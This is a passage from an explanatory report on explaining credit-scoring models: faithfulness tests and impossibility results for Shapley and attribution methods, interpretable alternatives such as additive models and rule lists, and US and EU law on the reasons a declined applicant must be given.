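comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the rationale removed)

The score s is now the predicted probability. Keeping only the marks in a good rationale should preserve most of the score, so lower sufficiency is better. Removing those marks should eliminate most of it, so higher comprehensiveness is better. We can compare two rationales for Applicant A, who has a 50% probability of default, by resetting marks to the clean record. We reset the marks outside the rationale to measure sufficiency and those in it to measure comprehensiveness.

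| Rationale | Probability if kept alone | Sufficiency (low is better) | Probability if removed | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation and young file | 31.0% | 19.0 points | 10.0% | 40.0 points |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 23.1% | 26.9 points | 4.7% | 45.3 points |

Utilisation and the young file score highest on sufficiency, because keeping them together preserves their interaction. Utilisation and delinquency score highest on comprehensiveness, because removing utilisation already destroys that interaction, and removing the delinquency next then has a larger effect than removing the young file. A bank that could give only two reasons could defend either pair by citing a published test.

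All of these tests also inherit the problem of impossible records, since they too reset some inputs and leave related ones alone.

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known in advance. Oh did this for interactions, and Sudjianto and Burakov did it for simulated credit files. It works well for questions that a formula settles, such as which inputs the model uses or which pairs interact. But a known formula doesn't always supply a correct attribution. The small credit model's formula doesn't specify how to divide the 1.2, so a test that marked 0.6 each as the right answer would assume Shapley's symmetry axiom. Good results on artificial models also may not carry over to a bank's own model. Krishna and colleagues imply this when they object to such tests because most real applications have no known answer to compare with.

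### Why the tests conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the tests infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two attributions is better. Their example uses one model, one record with four yes/no inputs, and three attributions, each of which scores best on a different test. The model's output never falls when an input changes from no to yes, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

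A test of an explanation can be broken down into three choices: which altered records to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Eight published tests fit this scheme. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the model's score, some check whether disturbing the chosen inputs changes the score, and others check whether the chosen inputs are enough to support it.

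The researchers conclude that the tests conflict because the same explanation can be read as different claims. "Utilisation and young file" could mean that the refusal depends on these inputs or that they are enough to produce it. One can judge whether either claim is accurate, but not whether the list alone is. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure of faithfulness. A bank has to decide which claim it is making and then justify the test it uses for that claim.

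This argument applies only to tests that compare a model's outputs. Someone could hold that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the steps inside the model, as an attribution graph is meant to. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this as a rival idea of faithfulness, but their scheme does not express it.

They try out their approach on the notices that US lenders send to declined applicants, using the Wells Fargo procedure that ranks groups of inputs by their Shapley values. They show that, for notices of a fixed length k, choosing the largest contributions amounts to maximising

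correlation of [ s(x) − s(x with group D reset) ] with [ share of the notice's k reasons that are in D ]

D is a random set of factors that the test resets to the reference's values, drawn with the same weights as in KernelSHAP. The procedure therefore chooses the notice whose reasons best track the falls in the log odds. This form shows two choices that the bank needs to defend.

Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use an approved profile near the cutoff as the reference against which a refused applicant is compared. In a notice, the bank explains why it refused the application instead of approving it, one of the official examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference.

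The other choice is how to treat interactions, and the researchers find arguments on both sides. Suppose a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the utilisation would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the utilisation figure in the credit file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

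Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If an applicant has two marks and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, removing one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Similarly, correcting only Applicant A's delinquency or only the young file would not reverse the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule and leave open how the test should score and combine its comparisons. They consider only refusals made by a model and a threshold, without human intervention.

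FinRegLab, a US research organisation, ran a large practical trial of such tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, testing tools from seven companies and open-source tools on consumer credit models. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), found that some of the tools could reliably identify inputs behind a model's refusals, but that no single tool did best on every test. This is encouraging for a bank that tests a tool on its own model before relying on it. As Shanklin and colleagues note, FinRegLab judged the reasons by its own criteria, so its results don't settle which criteria a notice should meet.

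### A limit on what attributions can reveal

People often use attributions to predict how a small change in an input would affect the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many kinds of model, SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee that such predictions are correct. For example, even if utilisation has a contribution of 2.0, lowering it a little might not lower the score.

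The idea behind the proof is visible with one input. Imagine two neural networks that score applicants on card utilisation alone.

| Utilisation | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 60% | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| 70% | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| 80% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

An applicant at 80% utilisation scores −1.0 on both networks. The difference from a reference at 0% is 2.0, so any method whose contributions must sum to that difference attributes 2.0 to utilisation on both networks. But paying the card down to 70% lowers the score on network 1 and raises it on network 2, and someone who sees only the 2.0 can't tell which network produced it.

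The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness: the contributions sum to the whole difference. The other, which Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity, is that if the score is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, each input gets what it would have got alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The researchers then imagine someone who has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "the score rises with utilisation" and "the score falls with utilisation", using only the attribution. Whatever rule this person follows,

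specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the kinds of model the bank might have are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, chosen to give the attribution any desired value. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

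A linear model can't, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover the small credit model, because its inputs are yes/no. Boosted trees don't strictly satisfy the second assumption, since their output moves in steps, but a large ensemble can approximate the curves in the table closely enough to cause the same confusion.

Many lenders require the score to move in only one direction as an input worsens. This requirement would rule out network 2 and establish the direction of the effect without any attribution, but it would not establish the size. A third network could climb to −1.0 by 60% utilisation and stay flat from there. Utilisation would again get an attribution of 2.0, but paying down the card from 80% to 70% would not change the score.

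A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but attributions may do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. For one family of simple curves, they prove that the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the effect more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. For 20 test records per dataset, they moved each chosen input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and which inputs the output was most sensitive to.

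SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as expected, because they describe how the model behaves close to the record. None did well on images.

Despite the theorem, the contribution of 2.0 correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the reference's. One can also still learn how the model behaves near the applicant by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found, if the output can't change too abruptly. For a single input, a bank could try every whole percentage of utilisation from 80 down to 0 in 81 runs. This takes far less computation than many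 SHAP calculations and tells the applicant more about what to do.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail to represent even some very simple functions in which just one group of inputs is correlated, but that attributions to groups of inputs can represent them.

### Irrelevant inputs with large Shapley values

A second line of criticism compares Shapley values with sufficient reasons. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They calculate Shapley values exactly, using the average decision over all possible records when some inputs are unknown, so sampling error can't explain their findings.

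The small credit model gives a mild example. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with low utilisation, a recent delinquency and a young file. Low utilisation is the only sufficient reason for the approval, so the other two inputs are irrelevant. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average refusal rate is 3/8. With a refusal counting as 1, the Shapley values for this approval are −11/24 for utilisation and 1/24 each for delinquency and file age, although one might have expected zero for the two irrelevant inputs.

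Worse cases exist. Suppose a model gives everyone with a recent delinquency a score of 1. It gives people without one a score of 2 if their file is young and −2 if it is not. An applicant has both a delinquency and a young file, and half of all people have each mark, independently. Delinquency fixes this applicant's score at 1 whatever the age of the file. The calculation needs four averages:

- 0.5 if neither fact is known
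- 1 if only the delinquency is known
- 1.5 if only the young file is known
- 1 if both are known

Delinquency adds 0.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The young file adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. All the credit therefore goes to the young file, which made no difference to the score, and none to the delinquency that determined it. Choosing a single reference doesn't fix this, because measured against someone with neither mark, delinquency gets 1 and the young file gets 2.

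Marques-Silva and Huang's example is a decision tree with four yes/no inputs, all of which are 0 for the person in question. Fixing inputs 2, 3 and 4 guarantees the decision, and changing any one of them would reverse it. Input 1 is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already collected examples in which relevant inputs have Shapley values of exactly zero while irrelevant inputs have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings can occur with any number of yes/no inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports that an irrelevant input can also have the largest score in further kinds of classifier.

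These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often a credit model would produce one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that to later research. The two-input model above is odd because a missed payment improves the score of anyone with a young file, and few lenders would accept it.

### Two replies

One reply is that Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance in this sense. In the two-input model, learning that a file is young changes the score one should expect, and the Shapley value records that change. The dummy axiom, which gives zero to an input that never changes the value of a coalition, still holds. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and rejects it, because it finds no meaning for the numbers that would not mislead a person making a decision. It also quotes an early justification of the method, which says that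 a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and presents its examples as disproving that claim.

The axiom that an input with "no influence on the prediction" gets a Shapley value of zero applies only to inputs that influence no one's result. An input that had no influence on this applicant's result can still get a nonzero value. Someone who knows this can use Shapley values without being misled, but a declined applicant who receives a ranked list of reasons will almost certainly assume that each one affected their own result.

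The other reply accepts the examples and changes the calculation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function and keeps Shapley's averaging. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a replacement value function modelled on voting power in game theory. A coalition of inputs is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-input model, delinquency alone guarantees the prediction, so it gets a score of 1 and the young file gets 0. For the approved applicant with low utilisation, utilisation gets 1 and the other inputs get 0.

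For Applicant A's refusal, the new values are 2/3 for utilisation and 1/6 each for delinquency and the young file. These match the Shapley values for the decision with a clean record as the reference, because in the small model a set of marks guarantees a refusal exactly when it would cause one on a clean record. So if every mark in a rule can only count against the applicant, a bank may already be able to get these numbers by computing ordinary Shapley values against a clean record.

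However, the new scores, like sufficient reasons, don't show how far the applicant was from the cutoff. Computing them also requires checking whether sets of inputs are sufficient, which is slow for large ensembles. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* concludes that its replacement scores are at least as hard to compute exactly as the original ones, but it also proposes simple changes to the SHAP program that avoid some of the faults.

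### When the lender chooses the explanation

A lender choosing an explanation method may have motives other than accuracy, such as avoiding complaints or keeping a regulator's attention away from an awkward input. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines such "adversarial" situations, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the point that the ambiguity of post hoc explanations can let a provider choose ones that are hard to contest.

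A lender can change the reasons it gives without saying anything false. Changing the reference replaced utilisation with file age as Applicant A's leading reason, and changing the scale from log odds to probabilities replaced delinquency with file age as the second. Each version is calculated correctly by a respectable method. A lender that preferred not to mention file age, perhaps because using it disadvantages young people, could choose a reference and scale that kept it out of the top two reasons, and the applicant would have no grounds to call the result wrong.

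Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately make explanations misleading. The problem Bordt and colleagues raise is harder to police, because an honest lender makes the same kinds of choices as a dishonest one.

A bank can reduce its discretion by fixing the method, scale and reference before it sees the applications, and by recording them with each decision. An auditor with access to the model can then repeat the calculation, try other reasonable choices, and see which reasons still hold. Applicant A's utilisation would remain a reason under most of these choices, but not if the reference were someone whose utilisation is also high. The auditor can also test a stated reason by changing that input and running the model again. An applicant who has only the bank's letter can't make these checks, because they require access to the model.

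## Would a simpler model remove the problem?

A bank could do without many of these checks if it used a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use such models whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life, instead of adding post hoc explanations to a model that nobody can follow.

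### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that any simpler explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model's calculations everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and people can't tell which group they are in. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

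This objection is strong against surrogate models, which imitate another model's outputs, but weaker against narrower explanations. For example, the rule "Anyone with high utilisation and a recent delinquency is refused" is much simpler than the small credit model, yet it is true of that model without exception.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

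Her technical argument is that many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can understand, although finding it may be hard.

She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

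### The case against

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and analysts' time, but considers a flawed model worse in a high-stakes setting. She sees a bigger obstacle: companies profit from keeping models secret. Some also defend secrecy because applicants could exploit a published model. She replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the person's creditworthiness does.

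The more serious objection is that a simpler model may be less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, and a lender that gives these up will refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more who won't. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, argue that machine learning lets lenders use more information, particularly about people with little credit history, even though it makes disclosure duties less meaningful in practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have to accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance, with safeguards.

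*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models, the main interpretable alternative, are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, but warns that they lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate the data. How much accuracy a bank would lose therefore depends on its data and on which interpretable model it chooses.

### Additive models

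A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each function in a GAM can be a curve, which a bank can print as a chart. The points-based scorecard is a GAM whose functions change in steps. A GA²M adds functions of selected pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which can be shown in a two-way table or a contour map. Functional ANOVA splits an existing model into functions like these, whereas a GA²M is built from them.

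The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns these functions with boosted trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the program fits a small tree to the current errors using only one input, updates the errors, and moves on to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs for up to ten thousand iterations, and each tree makes only a small correction so that the order of the inputs hardly matters. The trees for each input then add up to a single curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls an EBM's explanations of individual predictions exact, because the contributions it reports are the numbers it adds up to make the prediction.

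The small credit model already has this form. Its single-input functions are 1.0U, 0.8D and, for file age, zero. Its one pairwise term is 1.2(U × Y). A bank could publish the whole model as a starting value of −3, 0.8 for a recent delinquency, and this table:

| | Older file | Young file |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 0 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Anyone can work out all eight scores from it. Applicant A can see that low card balances would take 2.2 off the score and that a young file would then add nothing to it. The Shapley values of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6 don't show either fact. A validator can see that the number to question is the extra 1.2 for a young file with high utilisation.

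Even here, someone who reads one chart at a time can misread the model. If the program centres each function so that it averages zero across applicants, as functional ANOVA does, the file-age chart shows extra risk for any young file. The reader needs the pairwise chart to see that this extra risk cancels out when utilisation is low.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM charts are often so jagged that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. An EBM can also have many charts. The default setting in Koike's tests allowed five pairs per input, or up to 115 pairwise charts for a credit file with 23 inputs. Koike's own model adds up 15 functions, each of which takes at most two inputs and is shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. On Adult, one of six public datasets in the comparison, it had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.929 for an EBM with pairs.

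### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as an input rises. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains that the boosting programs XGBoost and LightGBM enforce this while they build each tree. They reject splits that would put the higher risk on the wrong side, and they limit the values of the leaves.

Additive models can use thresholds to provide the same guarantee. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) show this in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* for an outside risk estimate in which higher values are safer. Applicants get 0.768 risk points if their estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. Everyone with a recorded estimate also gets −1.094 points. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and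 gets 1.799 points in total. Because none of the threshold amounts is negative, a worse estimate can never reduce an applicant's risk points.

Constraints rule out some of the strangest reasons. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a credit history of more than 24 years counted against an applicant. A constraint on the length of credit history would have prevented this, but it would also have made the model less accurate, because the pattern was true in the simulated population. Even with constraints, an ensemble has hundreds of trees, so the bank still needs post hoc explanations.

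### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that applies decides the case. Rudin describes CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for predicting rearrest within two years. Its three rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

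The small model's decisions also fit in three rules, but CORELS would not find them with this formula. No applicant in the small model has more than a 50% chance of default, so a list that approves everyone makes as few errors as any other. To reproduce the cutoff of −1.5, the lender would have to count each missed default as heavily as about 4.5 wrongly refused loans.

A rule list also gives no risk estimate that a lender could use to set an interest rate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) add in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that rules don't naturally suit credit data with many numerical inputs, and they prefer additive models.

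### How much accuracy is lost?

That 2018 paper was an entry in a public challenge for which FICO released about 10,000 records of home equity credit lines, with 23 inputs. FICO asked for a model that predicted serious late payment within two years, along with explanations. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Chen, Lin and colleagues instead sorted the inputs into ten groups, calculated a default probability from each group, and combined the ten in a weighted sum. Across five random splits of the data, their model was on average as accurate as the common methods they compared it with, and it won FICO's Recognition Award. The result shows that a readable model can match complex ones on credit data, but small differences are hard to detect in a dataset of this size.

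In a 2025 test on LendingClub loans, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* used SHAP to rank a complex model's inputs, then trained interpretable models on the top ten, which cut the number of inputs by 88.5%. SHAP, a post hoc method, thus helped in designing models that need less post hoc explanation. These included an EBM and a penalised logistic tree regression, which adds terms taken from decision trees to an ordinary logistic regression. The paper reports performance comparable to XGBoost's.

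The older gains for ensembles were mostly over logistic regression, so they may overstate how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a GAM. In Koike's tests on Adult, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.907, an EBM without pairs 0.928 and an EBM with pairs 0.929, so nearly all the improvement came from fitting curves to individual inputs. But on a bike-sharing dataset, adding pairs cut the typical prediction error from about 100 to 49. A bank can fit both versions to see which case its own data resemble.

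Koklev provides the most detailed figures on monotonic constraints, from tests on five public datasets with three boosting programs. The table gives the range across the programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a higher score means less accurate predictions.

| Dataset | Test records | Inputs constrained | Relative loss of AUC | Relative increase in Brier score |
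|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| German Credit | 300 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |

A 1% loss from an AUC of 0.80 would leave 0.792. The model would then wrongly rank the non-defaulter as riskier in eight more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The German results are too uncertain to show a loss or a gain. Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets, but the two largest datasets also had few constrained inputs, so size may not be the only reason. On the Polish dataset, the predicted probabilities got much worse while the ranking changed little,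 which should concern banks that use such probabilities to set prices or capital.

*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost models trained on LendingClub data with and without monotonic constraints to see who is affected. The constraints pulled predictions towards the average, and predicted risk fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which would explain the constrained model's lower accuracy. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, put the loss "in the second decimal" in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*. If they mean AUC, that is a larger loss than Koklev found for the same lender, perhaps because Koklev constrained only three inputs. They also report that predicted risk rose for some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes.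 The study concludes that constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but a person close to the cutoff could still get a different decision.

A constrained ensemble can still outperform a traditional scorecard. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020) at the software company Intuit found that XGBoost with monotonic constraints beat a scorecard by 7% on the KS statistic. They used small businesses' transaction records.

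Outside credit, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a GA²M on 300 tabular datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods and performed comparably to XGBoost and LightGBM. The study also removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions, where the GA²M's performance dropped less than LightGBM's. A lender faces a similar situation when it starts accepting a new kind of applicant. However, this GA²M has a function for every pair of inputs, so with 23 inputs it has 253 pairwise functions, far more than a loan officer could study.

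### What a readable model leaves open

A model with no interactions removes the need to average over orders, but the bank must still choose a reference to compare the applicant with. For example, the scorecard −3 + 1.0U + 0.8D + 0.6Y makes the same eight decisions as the small model. If the bank compares Applicant A with the clean record, the leading reason is utilisation, at 1.0. If it compares A with the average of the invented training set, in which 40% have high utilisation, 20% a recent delinquency and 40% a young file, the leading reason is delinquency, at 0.64, followed by utilisation at 0.60 and the young file at 0.36.

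Correlated inputs make the points for each input arbitrary. If a late-fee flag is on for exactly the people with a recent delinquency, the model could give 0.8 to delinquency, or 0.4 to each, or 1.8 to delinquency and −1.0 to the flag. Everyone in the data would get the same score. The last version appears to reward late fees. A monotonic constraint would exclude it but would still allow the other two. Splitting the 0.8 could push delinquency below file age in a ranked list. An additive model does have an advantage here. If inputs don't interact, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so the bank can add the two halves to recover the 0.8.

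If the Rashomon set is large enough that it probably contains a readable model, it probably contains several, with different reasons for their predictions. For someone whose only risk factor is a young credit file, the scorecard gives an 8.3% chance of default and the small model gives 4.7%. The invented training set has about 24 such people, so the scorecard predicts about two defaults among them and the small model about one. No bank could choose between the models on that evidence. Rudin sees the choice as a chance for experts to pick the model that makes the most sense to them.

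Even with a readable formula, the bank also has to choose which reasons to report. For one high-risk person in the FICO data, Chen, Lin and colleagues listed four leading factors by taking the two largest factors from each of the two largest groups. The last two were the same characteristic, average account age, with different cutoffs (48 months or less and 69 months or less).

Some inputs are the outputs of other models that outsiders cannot inspect. The outside risk estimate in the FICO challenge is a consolidated score derived from credit bureau data, and Sudjianto and Burakov left it out when they analysed the same records. In the challenge entry, moving from the best range of that estimate to the worst adds 2.893 points within its group. Every step of that calculation is visible, but if the estimate is the reason for a refusal, the applicant learns only that another model scored them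 as high risk.

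## What must a declined applicant be told?

In the United States, a lender that declines an applicant because of another company's credit score must do more than say so. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to give specific reasons for the refusal itself. The European Union relies mainly on data protection law, which entitles people to an explanation of how an automated system reached its result. None of these laws requires a particular technique, such as Shapley values or decision paths, so the bank has to work out which techniques produce the information it must give.

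### Reasons and key factors in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can send the reasons at once or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms, unless it does so for all or nearly all accounts in the same class. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the lender must give the principal reasons, and that these must be specific and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

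Regulation B, which implements ECOA, includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons. If the real reason isn't on the list, the lender can't tick the nearest one. It has to change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's broader "insufficient credit references". Massachusetts accused Earnest of a similar failing, alleging that its employees picked substitute reasons from a menu.

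The FCRA applies when a lender bases a refusal at least partly on a consumer report and has used a credit score. It defines the score's "key factors" as everything that adversely affected the applicant's score, listed in order of their effect on it. The list is generally limited to four factors, with an exception when the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

The two laws can require different answers about the same refusal. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's bureau score, but the bank refused the loan mainly because the applicant's income was too low. The card balances are the key factor in the score, while the low income is the principal reason for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

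For Applicant A, the bank could list all three marks and avoid any argument about which are principal. A bank whose model has 23 inputs can't do this, so its choice of reference and scale affects what the applicant reads.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, a lender shouldn't use a model to refuse people if it can't find out why the model scored them badly.

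Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and concerned reasons that are too vague. If an algorithm turns someone down because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history". In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission had already alleged that the lender CompuCredit restricted credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

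A lender doesn't have to explain why a factor predicts default, so the applicant depends on the factor's name being precise. This limits how far a bank can simplify a notice by grouping inputs. If it groups balance, limit and utilisation as "use of revolving credit", the applicant still knows where to look, but if it groups delinquency and file age as "credit history", the applicant can't tell whether the problem was missed payments or a short record.

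Some lawyers thought the CFPB had gone too far. *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), an article from the US law firm Covington, objected that the bureau had issued the second circular without public input and with hostility to new technology.

Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The bureau did not discuss either circular individually. It said it was withdrawing the documents because it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

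The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons. Circular 2023-03 stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements on lenders. The rules against ticking the nearest reason and against concealing a surprising one come from Regulation B and its official commentary, and the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA, which only Congress can change. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's official view of cases such as the profession example.

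Enforcement has probably changed more. The CFPB said it would not prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. But state attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce consumer finance law, and Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

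The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The amendments remove liability for unintended discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. They do not change section 1002.9, on notices. The amended commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) restates that lenders must send a notice under that section when someone does not qualify for one of those programmes.

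The first amendment affects what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose a notice cites a short credit history, and members of one ethnic group tend to have shorter histories than other applicants. The applicant could have argued under the old rule that the lender had to justify a factor with this effect, but under the new commentary, ECOA covers a neutral factor only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

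The duty to give reasons is not in dispute, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers unintended effects. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to stop all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them.

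### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the main ruling on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

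A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

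An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce that ruling because it thought the company had done its duty. CK took the city to court. A court-appointed expert said that the company should at least give her:

- the personal data it had used
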